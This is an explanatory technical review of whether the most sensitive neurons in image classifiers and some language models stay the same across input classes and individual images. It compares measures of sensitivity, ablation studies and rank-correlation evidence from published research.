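# Whether the most sensitive neurons in a network stay the same across input classes and individual images

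## What neuron sensitivity is, and what it would mean for it to be stable

Neuron sensitivity can mean either how much a neuron's output changes when the network's input changes slightly, or how much the network's output changes when the neuron is altered. Either measure can be used to rank neurons from most to least sensitive. In a network that classifies images, the most sensitive neurons may be the same for every image, the same only for images of one class, or different from image to image.

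Several methods depend on whether the same neurons stay sensitive across images. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) makes a classifier harder to fool by identifying its most sensitive neurons and retraining the network to hold them steady. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) lists vulnerable neurons using one collection of images, then damps those neurons on others. Such a list is useful on new images only to the extent that its neurons are still the sensitive ones there.

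### Neurons, layers and class scores

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and passes them through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. Training sets the weights. The final layer produces one number for each class, the class score (or logit), and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The class with the second-highest score is the runner-up class.

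Much of the direct evidence on sensitivity dates from 2018 to 2020 and concerns convolutional networks. A neuron in such a network applies the same few weights at every position of the image, so its output is a map of numbers, called a channel. Zhang and colleagues treat each channel as one neuron, as do Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*. In a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches, a neuron gives one number per patch, and these numbers can likewise be grouped as the output of one neuron.

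Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" much more narrowly in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, where it means an individual weight. Removing one deletes a single connection and leaves the unit at the end of it in place. A channel can hold thousands of these weights, so results about weights need a separate test before they can be applied to channels.

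### Response sensitivity: how much the neuron moves

Response sensitivity is the amount by which a neuron's output changes when the input changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues, in a paper they revised in 2020, measure it on pairs of images, each pair consisting of an original and a perturbed copy:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/d) ‖a(xᵢ) − a(xᵢ′)‖₁

N is the number of pairs, xᵢ is the i-th image, xᵢ′ is its perturbed copy, a(x) is the neuron's output on image x, and d is the number of positions in that output. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences across positions. Dividing by d gives the mean difference per position, which the formula then averages over the N pairs.

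A channel with four positions might have the values 0, 1, 2 and 1 on the original image and 0, 2, 2 and 0 on the perturbed copy. The absolute differences are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Because the differences are absolute, a rise in one position does not cancel a fall in another. If the same channel has an average difference of 0.1 on a second image, its response sensitivity over the two images is 0.3. The images included in the average are the sample set. The k neurons with the highest response sensitivity in a layer form its sensitive set. Zhang and colleagues use k = 20 in one experiment and the top tenth of each layer in others.

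The formula measures absolute change, which favours neurons with large outputs. A neuron whose output rises from 10 to 12 outranks one whose output rises from 0.5 to 1.5, although the second output has tripled. Zhang and colleagues also define a sensitivity ratio, which divides each change by the size of the neuron's output on the original image. They introduced it to compare layers, but it can also change the ranking of neurons within a layer.

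The formula doesn't specify how to make the perturbed copy, so the choice of perturbation is part of the measure. Zhang and colleagues mostly use adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead the network through changes too slight for people to notice. Their main method, projected gradient descent (PGD), alters the pixels in many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. They also tried plain random noise on VGG-16, a convolutional network, and the results show that which layers react most depends on the perturbation. The average sensitivity ratio rose from layer to layer under PGD, but under noise it peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly, and then climbed again.

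Other researchers have used milder and more familiar changes. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) uses the same difference of outputs, but with rotated, sheared or blurred copies. Kharyuk and colleagues applied twelve kinds of change to the inputs of three convolutional networks, including erasing a rectangle, removing the colour, flipping the image and shifting its hue, and calculated what share of the variation in each channel's output each change explained. Because this measure is relative, a channel can score high even if its output hardly changes in absolute terms. Which channels were sensitive depended on the change. One channel deep in VGG11 was notably sensitive to erasing, while one in the third stage of ResNet18 was sensitive to rolling the pixels sideways and to local blurring. The same channels were sometimes sensitive to related changes,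 as with grayscale and saturation, but the channels most sensitive to a single change showed no connection with those whose output varied most overall.

Adversarial perturbations add another complication because an attacker can aim them at a class. For each class, Zhang and colleagues took images of all the *other* classes and perturbed them until the network predicted that class. Their sensitive set for "cat" therefore comes from images of other things, perturbed to be classified as cats.

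### Effect on the output: how much the neuron matters

The other kind of sensitivity is how much a neuron affects the network's output. Researchers measure this in at least three ways.

The gradient of a class score with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the score changes as the neuron's output changes. If the gradient is 2, raising the neuron by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. For a channel, Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Choose Your Neuron*, average the gradient over positions:

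G = (1/d) Σⱼ ∂s/∂aⱼ

where s is the score of a chosen class and aⱼ is the channel's value at position j. One has to choose the class. On one and the same image a neuron can have a large gradient for the "cat" score and none for the "truck" score. The gradient also has a sign, since some neurons lower a score, and ranking by signed values gives a different order from ranking by size.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes around the neuron's current value. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, point out that it can be close to zero even when the output depends crucially on the neuron. For example, suppose a score equals a neuron's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for any higher value. If the neuron's value is 2, the gradient is zero because small changes don't affect the score, but setting the neuron to zero would reduce the score from 1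 to 0.

Ablation catches such cases. It replaces the neuron's output with a fixed value and measures how much worse the network performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, clamped single units, or whole channels in convolutional networks, and measured how much the network's loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, rose on test images. Clamping a unit to its average output did more damage than clamping it to zero, and they settled on zero. But ablation handles redundancy poorly. If two neurons carry the same information, removing either one does little damage, while removing both may do a lot. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives this as a reason that conclusions from single-neuron ablation can mislead.

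Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, turn the question around and ask how far one would have to push a neuron before the prediction changed. For neuron i and image x they define

Δ(i, x) = the δ with the smallest |δ| such that D(x) ≠ Dᵢ,δ(x)

where D(x) is the class that the network predicts and Dᵢ,δ is the same network with δ added to the output of neuron i. The scale runs backwards. A low Δ means that a small push is enough, so a *low* value means *high* sensitivity. The definition applies to one image at a time (only for the neurons that feed directly into the class scores is there a simple closed formula), and Suri and Evans then average over the training images to put the neurons in order.

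Suri and Evans designed Δ as an alternative to response-based measures. They objected that earlier work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, assumed a PGD attack under one particular limit on the pixels. Δ involves no change to the input, so it doesn't depend on a particular attack. This is an advantage, but it also means that Δ doesn't account for whether any input could move the neuron that far. When they attacked single neurons in adversarially trained networks, the attacks succeeded less often as Δ rose, as one would hope, but this pattern broke down beyond roughly the 400th of 512 neurons in the ranking. Those neurons barely varied across the dataset, and no input was likely to change them by as much as Δ.

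Still, the ranking of neurons by Δ is related to how much the network's accuracy depends on them. Removing the 20% of neurons with the lowest average Δ lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, while removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with those with the highest average Δ, made almost no difference.

These measures of effect can disagree. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several measures with the fall in the top class score when they ablated a channel, using the ten highest-ranking channels on each of 100 ImageNet photographs. The correlation with the ablation result was 0.487 for the gradient averaged along a path from a blank image to the real one, 0.92 for the gradient multiplied by the neuron's output, and 0.07 for the neuron's output alone. They regard the 0.92 as partly an artefact, because ablating one channel at a time is much like computing a crude gradient. Chen and colleagues,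 who worked with single weights, call their own three measures "complementary rather than interchangeable", and that description fits channels equally well.

The term "neuron sensitivity" has more than one meaning. Islam and colleagues use it in the heading of an analysis that multiplies each neuron's output by its gradient and sums over patches. This quantity concerns the neuron's effect on the network's output, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the term for a neuron's response to a changed input.

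### Opposite rankings from the same two neurons

A neuron whose activation changes a lot may have little effect on the network's prediction. For example, two neurons, A and B, might feed directly into the score for "cat" and no other score. The network predicts "cat" for a photograph, with a score 1.5 points higher than the runner-up, "dog".

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the original image | 5.0 | 1.0 |
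| Output on the perturbed copy | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| Outgoing weight to the "cat" score | 0.01 | 3 |
| **Response sensitivity** | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| **Gradient of the "cat" score** | 0.01 | 3 |
| **Fall in the "cat" score when the neuron goes to zero** | 0.05 | 3 |
| **Smallest push that changes the prediction** | about 150 | about 0.5 |

A's response sensitivity is forty times B's, but B ranks far higher on every measure of effect. Ablating B changes the prediction to "dog", while ablating A changes almost nothing. A's output would have to fall by about 150 to alter the prediction, but it is only 5 and cannot go below zero.

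An attacker who changes the pixels can move the score through a neuron only if the neuron responds to the pixels and the score responds to the neuron. The resulting change in the score is roughly the neuron's own change multiplied by its gradient, which is 0.04 for A and 0.3 for B. B ranks first by this product, as it does by gradient. If A's outgoing weight were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the change through A would be 0.4 and A would rank first, although B's gradient would still be thirty times as large. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this product in a measure they call conductance. It multiplies the neuron's response to the pixels by the output's response to the neuron at each step from a blank image to the real one, then adds up the results. Conductance is zero if the neuron's activation never changes or if nothing downstream depends on it.

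How often this happens in trained networks is a matter for measurement, and that takes a way to compare two rankings.

### Rank correlation

Rank correlation is a single number that measures how closely two orderings of the same neurons agree. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where d is the difference between a neuron's ranks in the two lists, the sum runs over all the neurons, and n is the number of neurons. With five neurons, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/20. The coefficient is 1 if the lists are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

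Suppose five neurons rank in the order A, B, C, D, E on one sample set and in one of the orders below on a second.

| Order on the second sample set | Rank correlation with A, B, C, D, E | Top two |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 1 | A, B |
| B, A, C, D, E | 0.9 | A, B |
| A, C, B, D, E | 0.9 | A, C |
| B, E, C, A, D | 0 | B, E |
| E, D, C, B, A | −1 | E, D |

When A and B swap places, each moves by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the coefficient is 0.9. In the fourth row, A drops three places, E rises three, and B and D move by one each, so the squared differences add up to 20 and the coefficient is 0.

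Zhang and colleagues used this coefficient to compare the two kinds of sensitivity. In the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, trained on the ten classes of small CIFAR-10 images, they ranked the neurons by response sensitivity and by direct contribution to the score of the class the attack was aiming at. A neuron's direct contribution is its output on the adversarial copy multiplied by its weight into that score. The rank correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across classes and averaged 0.428. On ResNet-18 with 200 ImageNet classes, it was above 0.40 for more than half of the classes. The link is positive, as they conclude, but far from perfect agreement. Some of the agreement may also come from the definitions, because both quantities depend on the neuron's output on the adversarial copy.

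A second experiment suggests a closer connection. They scaled down the outputs of the most response-sensitive tenth of neurons in VGG-16, and accuracy on ordinary images had collapsed by the time those outputs had fallen to about 70% of normal. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen, less sensitive neurons did little harm. So the neurons whose outputs change most under attack include some that the network relies on. This test also favors neurons with large outputs, though, because a 30% cut removes more from a large output than from a small one. The two kinds of sensitivity overlap in practice, but a finding about one is still weak evidence about the other.

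### What could stay the same, and over which images

"The sensitive neurons are stable" can be a claim about the sizes of the sensitivity values, their order, or which neurons belong to the most sensitive group. If every value in a layer halves from one sample set to the next, the sizes change but the order stays the same. Suri and Evans's Δ is prone to this kind of change. When an image's top two scores are nearly equal, a small change to almost any neuron that affects them will change the prediction, so Δ falls across the layer, though the ranking may stay the same.

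The top k neurons can stay the same while their order changes, but a small change in order near the cut-off can replace one of them. The second and third rows of the table both have a rank correlation of 0.9, yet one keeps both members of the top two and the other loses one, because the swaps happen at different places in the ranking. In a layer of 512 neurons, the coefficient mostly reflects the hundreds of neurons in the middle and at the bottom, so it can be high while the top twenty change, or mediocre while they stay the same. Researchers therefore often report an overlap measure as well, which counts the neurons that two sensitive sets share. How much a cut-off at k means depends on how the sensitivity values are distributed. Zhang and colleagues saw a marked gap between the top tenth and the rest in the layers they plotted. Without such a gap, the neurons just above and just below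 the cut-off have nearly the same sensitivity, and a slightly different sample will swap them.

Stability can also vary in scope. The ranking of neurons by sensitivity may stay the same across images of one class (two sets of cat photographs), across classes (cats and trucks), or across whole datasets from different sources.

Averages can hide whether the most sensitive neurons stay the same from image to image. Zhang and colleagues' S and the averaged Δ both rank neurons over a sample set, but that ranking may not match the one for any single image. Imagine three neurons and two cat photographs. On one photograph their sensitivities are 9, 5 and 0, and on the other they are 0, 5 and 9. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4.5, so the middle neuron ranks as the most sensitive "for cats", although it is not the most sensitive on either photograph. If trucks show the same mixture, the two class averages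 will be identical even though the rankings differ between images within each class.

A sensitivity ranking that depends on the class is also different from class selectivity, which researchers have studied more often. A neuron is selective if its output is much higher for one class than for the others. A neuron that averages 10 on dogs and 2 on cats is selective, but it is equally sensitive on both if perturbation changes its output by 0.5 in each case. Selectivity is also not a substitute for measuring a neuron's effect on the network's output. Morcos and colleagues found that the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095 in small networks trained on handwritten digits, and −0.428 in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

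There are three views on how much the sensitivity ranking depends on the input. The first is that the sensitive neurons are a property of the trained network, so largely the same ones rank highest whatever images the network is given. The second is that they depend on the class, so images of cats share one sensitive set and images of trucks share another. The third is that they differ from image to image even within a class, so a ranking for "cats" is an average that may describe few individual photographs of cats.

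## The case that the sensitive neurons are a property of the network

A trained network applies the same weights to every image. If those weights determine how strongly each neuron reacts and how much the output depends on it, then the choice of image matters little, and one list of sensitive neurons will hold for every class and for new images. This can be proved for one kind of network.

### The linear case

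Without ReLU or any similar function, a classifier is linear. Each neuron's output is then a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, a(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the total weight that each pixel has on its way to the neuron. If a small change δ is added to the image x, the neuron's output changes by

a(x + δ) − a(x) = w·δ

When a neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixels, its sensitivity does not depend on the image x. Suppose an image has two pixels, neuron A weights them 3 and 4, and neuron B weights them 1 and −1. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises A by 0.3 and B by 0.1, however dark or bright the image was. A ranks first on every image, so two sample sets always give the same order, whether they come from one class or from two.

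The ranking does depend on how the pixels change. Brightening the first pixel by 0.04 and darkening the second by 0.03 leaves A unchanged, because 0.12 − 0.12 = 0, but raises B by 0.07. Random noise averages over all such directions. If each pixel receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the formula that Zhang and colleagues use for response sensitivity tends towards about 0.8σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight list (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). A has length 5 and B about 1.4, so A is more sensitive to noise on any set of images. In a linear classifier, the adversarial perturbation that best raises one class score over another has the same direction for every image, but that direction differs between pairs of classes. Even a linear network can therefore have different sensitive neurons for different target classes if an attack supplies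 the perturbations.

Linearity also makes some measures of a neuron's effect on the output the same on every image. One is the gradient of a given class score with respect to the neuron. The drop in score from ablating the neuron still varies between images, because it equals the neuron's output multiplied by its weight into the score. If the weight is 3, ablating the neuron lowers the score by 15 on an image where its output is 5, and doesn't change the score on an image where its output is 0.

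One part of almost every real classifier is linear, namely the step from the last layer of neurons to the class scores. For these neurons Suri and Evans give a formula for Δ, the smallest push that changes the prediction:

Δ(i, x) = (s_y − s_c) / (W_ic − W_iy)

Here s_y is the score of the image's class, s_c is the score of a competing class, and W_iy and W_ic are neuron i's weights into those two scores. The numerator is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it scales all the pushes equally and doesn't change their order. In a network with only two classes, every image therefore gives the same ranking of last-layer neurons by the size of Δ, no matter how many nonlinear layers come before. With ten classes, the competing class can vary from image to image, so the ranking is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

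### A ceiling on how far a neuron can move

Some of the linear result survives in ordinary networks. A first-layer neuron receives the pixels directly, so the weighted sum inside it changes by w·δ, and this can never exceed the length of its weights times the size of the change:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖δ‖

ReLU cannot increase the difference, so the bound still holds. For an input change of size 0.1, neuron A's output can change by at most 0.5 and neuron B's by at most 0.14, on any image of any class. In a convolutional network, the same is true at each position of the channel, with δ restricted to the image patch that affects the neuron's output there.

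The ceiling is useful mainly for ruling neurons out. If a first-layer neuron's weights have length 0.01 and its neighbours' weights are of ordinary size, no photograph will make it one of the sensitive neurons. A neuron with a high ceiling may still stay well below it, either because the perturbation is nearly at right angles to the weights or because the image leaves the neuron's sum below zero, where ReLU holds the output at zero.

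In deeper layers, a neuron's ceiling is the length of its weight vector times the largest change the previous layer could have passed on. That largest change is the same for every neuron in the layer, so the neurons with the longest weight vectors still have the highest ceilings. But it compounds from layer to layer, and after a few layers the ceilings are usually so far above the changes that actually occur that they rule out almost nothing.

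### Large weights and important weights

If the size of the weights determined which neurons are most sensitive, one could list those neurons without running any images through the network. Research on pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, offers some support for this. Morcos and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which the sum of the absolute weights in a filter (the set of weights that produces one channel) correlated strongly with the damage from removing that filter.

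Chen and colleagues tested the idea on single weights and found much less agreement. They set weights to zero one at a time in LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, ranked them by the accuracy lost, and compared the top tenth with the largest tenth by absolute value. At best, the two lists shared slightly more than 25% of their weights. Unrelated lists would share about 10%, so size partly predicts which weights matter for accuracy, but most of the accuracy-critical weights were not among the largest.

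The largest weights did matter as a group. Adding the same constant to the largest tenth of the weights in ResNet-18 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, while doing so to a random tenth lowered it by 6. Chen and colleagues also removed weights and retrained the rest. They traced the damage that retraining couldn't repair to a narrow band around the top 0.1%.

Noise could also explain the low overlap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one weight from a large network changes accuracy by about as much as noise does. The ranking by accuracy is therefore unreliable and would overlap little with any other ranking. Chen and colleagues also report no variance estimates.

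Even if we take the result at face value, it only counts against sorting weights by size as a way to find the sensitive neurons. Those neurons could still be a property of the network. A neuron's effect depends on the size of its incoming weights, but also on its outgoing weights and on what the other neurons contribute. All of that could be the same for every image without showing up in a list of weights sorted by size, so checking whether it is the same requires testing the network on images.

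### One list for a whole dataset

In Suri and Evans's removal experiments, a single ranking, averaged over all classes, separated the neurons a network needs from those it can work without. Removing the most sensitive 20% lowered robustness, the accuracy that remains under attack, by 3 points, in addition to the 9-point drop in ordinary accuracy. Suri and Evans had hoped that removing sensitive neurons would make a network harder to fool, but no amount of pruning did so without ruining accuracy. The pattern was the same in ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

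The least sensitive neurons give the better argument for a fixed ranking. The outputs of neurons ranked below about 400th of 512 barely vary across the dataset, so these neurons are unlikely to be among the most responsive on cats or on trucks. The number of such neurons depends on training. Adversarial training pushed more outputs to zero than ordinary training did, while a training penalty that Suri and Evans designed to reduce sensitivity left nearly all neurons active.

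If the same neurons always rank lowest, the whole ranking can look more stable than it is. Suppose the same 112 neurons in a layer of 512 always come last, while the other 400 fall in an unrelated order on each sample set. The expected rank correlation between two sample sets is then about 0.51. (If a share p of the neurons always comes last and the order is otherwise random, the coefficient is about 3p(1 − p).) Only the identity of the neurons that hardly do anything is stable here, but someone who saw 0.51 might conclude that the sensitive neurons are moderately stable.

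The best evidence for the top of the ranking is the damping experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They damped the most response-sensitive tenth of neurons, using the same neurons for every image, and accuracy collapsed once the outputs of those neurons had fallen to about 70% of normal. At 95% of normal, the network was about as accurate on clean images as the control (the average of three random draws of less sensitive neurons), and it resisted attacks better. That advantage reversed as the outputs fell further. Sensitivity may still differ between images, but one list was enough to find neurons on which accuracy across the test set depends.

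*Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* uses a single list of sensitive neurons to select test images. The method adds up each neuron's response over all the candidate images, keeps the top tenth, and scores every image by how much those neurons' outputs change when the image is altered. High scores are meant to identify images that the network misclassifies. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 71.4% of the top-scoring 5% of images were misclassified, against 28.8% of a random selection. A list that was wrong for most images would probably not do so well. But the method built the list from the same images it scored, and longer lists worked even better, so the useful signal may be how much the neurons change overall rather than which ones change.

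### Neurons that specialise in one class

Specialised neurons are the obvious threat to a fixed list. If "cat neurons" decided which images were cats and "truck neurons" decided which were trucks, the set of neurons that matter would have to change with the class. The 2018 deletion study by Morcos and colleagues is therefore important to the case for a fixed set. They gave each unit a selectivity index,

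(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean output on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean output on all the others. A unit that averages 10 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 8/12, or 0.67. They then deleted units one at a time from three networks, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Highly selective units were no more important than the rest. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the negative correlation between selectivity and importance came mostly from the early layers, and the two were unrelated in the later layers. Results were much the same with mutual information, a measure that can also be high for units that carry information about several classes. Morcos and Barrett (2018) write in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a plain-language account for the AI company DeepMind, that "cat neurons" may be easier to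 interpret but are no more important than neurons whose activity looks confusing.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research (2020)* recounts how Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty on class selectivity to the training loss, and concludes that networks don't need to learn selective units. Reducing selectivity also made networks more robust to natural corruptions of the images, although experiments that removed many units at once had suggested that selectivity helps a little. If a network has no selective units, there is one less reason to expect it to rely on different neurons for different classes.

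### What an average leaves open

All of this evidence measures importance over many classes at once, and neurons that affect individual classes very differently can have the same average. Suppose that deleting neuron P raises the loss by 0.1 on every class, while deleting neuron Q raises it by 1 on cats and has no effect on the other classes. Over ten equally common classes, both average 0.1. Over a thousand, Q averages only 0.001 and ranks far below P, although it is still ten times as important as P for cats.

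The deletion study by Morcos and colleagues measured the rise in loss on the whole test set, which weakens it as evidence for a fixed set of sensitive neurons. When deleting a selective unit harms its own class, averaging over all the classes dilutes that harm. The finding that selective units are no more important on average is therefore compatible with their being crucial to their own classes.

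The same applies to the removal experiments. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a loss of 9 points overall could be 9 points in every class, or 90 points in one class and none elsewhere. Suri and Evans's total doesn't distinguish between the two. The collapse in Zhang and colleagues' damping experiment doesn't show that the classes share the same crucial neurons either, because damping a list that pooled a few from each class would also have made the whole network collapse.

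*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation (2018)* examined classes separately and found that most units contribute mainly to a subset of them. As a control, it compared the units with an equal number of random mixtures of units. Single units were more specialised than the mixtures, but the two differed little in their effect on overall accuracy. So for many units in these networks, being important on average does not imply being important for each class, at least when importance means effect on the output. Response sensitivity could still behave differently. When Zhang and colleagues compared target classes, they found similar sets of sensitive neurons in the early layers but not in the late ones.

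### Language models

Since 2025, some of the boldest claims that certain neurons matter on every input have come from research on language models. These models take tokens (words or pieces of words) as input instead of images, so the question becomes whether the same neurons matter across different texts, tasks and languages.

Much of this work measures how active neurons are, which is not the same as sensitivity. *Darkness Visible (2026)* describes seven "consensus" neurons in a language model, with activity rates between 79% and 91% over 512,000 tokens. Their inactivity follows a pattern. One of them, for example, fires in the middle of clauses and stops at clause boundaries. A neuron can also be active all the time but have low response sensitivity, because its activation hardly changes when the input does.

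In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) ran 100 prompts for each of three tasks (answering questions, summarising and translating) through Llama3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, and took the 40% most active neurons in each layer. Any two tasks shared 68% to 72% of these neurons, and all three shared about 60%. If the lists were unrelated, two would share 40% and all three 16%. Batches of ten prompts from the same task shared 58.6% to 69.5% of their most active neurons, no more than different tasks did. Smaller batches are noisier, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the difference between tasks could have come from the choice of prompts.

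However, Kabakibo and colleagues also report that what they call task-specific neurons, which they again describe as the top 40% for each task, overlap by only 24% to 26% between tasks. That would be below chance on the first measure, so the two figures must be based on different definitions, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The definition of a shared neuron matters in other studies too. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language (2025)* counts a neuron as shared only if it is important in every language tested. Testing another language can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so the set's size means little without knowing how many languages were tested.

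Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, come closest to the question about image classifiers, because they start by measuring how sensitive each neuron's response is. They add random noise to the numbers that represent a text and rank neurons by their average absolute change over 100 noisy copies. Then they silence neurons from the top of the ranking, one more at a time, until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has risen at least tenfold. Across 21 models this took between 3 and 45 neurons. In Gemma-7B, silencing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to more than 10²¹.

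The main experiments identified these neurons from a single 30-token Wikipedia passage. Silencing them severely damaged the models' performance on large collections of other text, and three models with 70 billion weights or more dropped to zero on all seven benchmarks, which included science questions, mathematics and programming. This is strong evidence that neurons identified from one input can matter for very different ones. The seven benchmark results aren't independent confirmations, though, because a model that can't produce coherent text will fail any test. After the intervention, Llama-3.3-70B answered simple questions with strings of slashes.

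The damage also depended on silencing the whole group. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical neurons and a perplexity of 17.9 with none silenced. Silencing one raised perplexity to at most 18.5, silencing three raised it to at most 24.9, and silencing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Deleting neurons one at a time, as Morcos and colleagues did, would have shown little of this effect.

Qin and colleagues also make the stronger claim that any text of more than ten tokens leads to the same critical neurons, whether it is news or biography, English or Chinese. Their procedure may favour that result. In Llama-3.3-70B, the number of critical neurons fluctuated under weaker noise and settled at seven only when the noise had a standard deviation of 5 or more. Noise that strong is more than a slight change to the input, and the more it obscures the text, the less the ranking can depend on the text.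 Agreement between texts under heavy noise is good evidence that the network has a fixed set of neurons that react to heavy noise, but it doesn't establish whether the same neurons would rank highest after the small changes that the definition of response sensitivity calls for.

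## The case that they depend on the class of the input

A classifier can tell classes apart only if some of its neurons carry information that matters more for one class than for another. A neuron that detects stripes helps identify zebras but is of little use for identifying dolphins. If many neurons are like this, each class has its own set of most sensitive neurons.

### Gradients on 10,000 animal photographs

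The most striking figures for this view come from Selvaraju and colleagues. They were developing a way to teach a network new classes from written descriptions, and for that they needed each class to have its own pattern of important neurons. They checked this with VGG-16 and AWA2, a collection of photographs of 50 animal species. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe a network trained on only 40 of the species, so the check may cover 40 classes rather than 50.)

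One study ran 10,000 randomly selected photographs through a network. For each photograph, it computed the average gradient of a class score with respect to each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, then ranked the neurons by these values. The average rank correlation was 0.817 between photographs of the same class and 0.076 across pairs of classes.

The 0.817 is an average over pairs of photographs of the same species. The order of the 512 neurons is much the same for two zebra photographs, even if they differ in pose, lighting and background. The 0.076 is an average over pairs of different species, such as zebras and dolphins, whose orders are almost unrelated. The paper doesn't specify whether this compares individual photographs or class averages. The result is convincing because the within-class figure shows how much the order varies with the choice of photograph alone,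 and that variation is far too small to explain a drop to 0.076.

Some pairs of species could still have similar rankings, even with an average of 0.076. Selvaraju and colleagues also fitted a linear formula that predicts a class's gradients from a description of the class, such as a list of its attributes, and tested it on classes left out of the fitting. The predicted and actual rankings had average correlations of 0.2 to 0.5. So the ranking depends partly on what the class looks like, and classes with similar descriptions probably share some of their important neurons.

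ReLU may account for part of the agreement within a class. While the same neurons stay on (have positive sums), the network behaves like a linear one and its gradients don't change. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 2b), where a and b are the outputs of two neurons in the measured layer, and the "zebra" score rises by three times the result. The later neuron adds 3 to the gradient for a and −6 to the gradient for b on every photograph where it is on, and nothing to either where it is off. Selvaraju and colleagues cite earlier work in which the pattern of on and off neurons changed much less often between inputs of the same class than between inputs of different classes.

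The result measures how neurons affect the output, not how they respond to a changed input, because nobody perturbed the photographs. Both the image and the class score changed with the species, so the correlation of 0.076 reflects both differences. The gradients are also signed, so a neuron with a gradient of 5 for "zebra" and −5 for "dolphin" moves from one end of the ranking to the other, even though by size it is among the most sensitive neurons for both classes. A near-zero correlation between signed rankings therefore doesn't prove that the most sensitive neurons differ between classes. Removing neurons and measuring the damage to each class is a more direct test.

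### How a neuron can be vital to one class and negligible on average

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, express in terms of information how averaging over classes dilutes a neuron's importance to one of them. They treat a neuron as simply on or off and compare how often it is on for one class, y, with how often it is on overall:

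D(y) = Σₜ P(t | y) log₂ [P(t | y) / P(t)]

Here t is either "on" or "off", P(t) is the share of all images on which the neuron is in state t, and P(t | y) is the same share among images of class y. D(y) is measured in bits and is zero if the neuron is on as often for class y as for images in general. The largest D(y) over all classes is a measure of selectivity. The average of D(y), weighted by how common each class is, is the mutual information between the neuron's state and the class.

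The gap between the two grows with the number of classes. An example is a neuron that is on for every zebra and off for everything else, when all classes are equally common.

| Number of classes | D(zebra) | Average over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.011 bits |

Identifying one class among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so on average this neuron provides roughly a thousandth of the information required. Overall accuracy is also an average, so it too makes the neuron's contribution look small.

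Amjad and colleagues also removed neurons in order of these measures from small networks trained on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, averaging results over 35 to 50 networks for each setting. When they ranked all the neurons of a digit network together, removing those with the least mutual information did more harm than removing neurons at random. This agrees with Morcos and colleagues' finding that selective neurons are no more important than others. But most of the low-scoring neurons were in the first layer, where they detect general features that later layers depend on. Within a single layer, removing the most informative or selective neurons did the most damage instead. This relationship was weaker in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer during training. Part of the evidence against class-specific neurons may therefore come from comparing neurons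 in different layers.

Selectivity is still an unreliable way to list the most sensitive neurons. Amjad and colleagues point out that if one class is especially easy to recognise, it can have the largest D(y) for every neuron in the layer. A list of the most selective neurons would then apply only to that class.

### Removing neurons and scoring each class separately

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* shows that removing one neuron can greatly reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. One neuron in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained here on 365 kinds of scene, responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the neurons in that layer, removing the neuron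 lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

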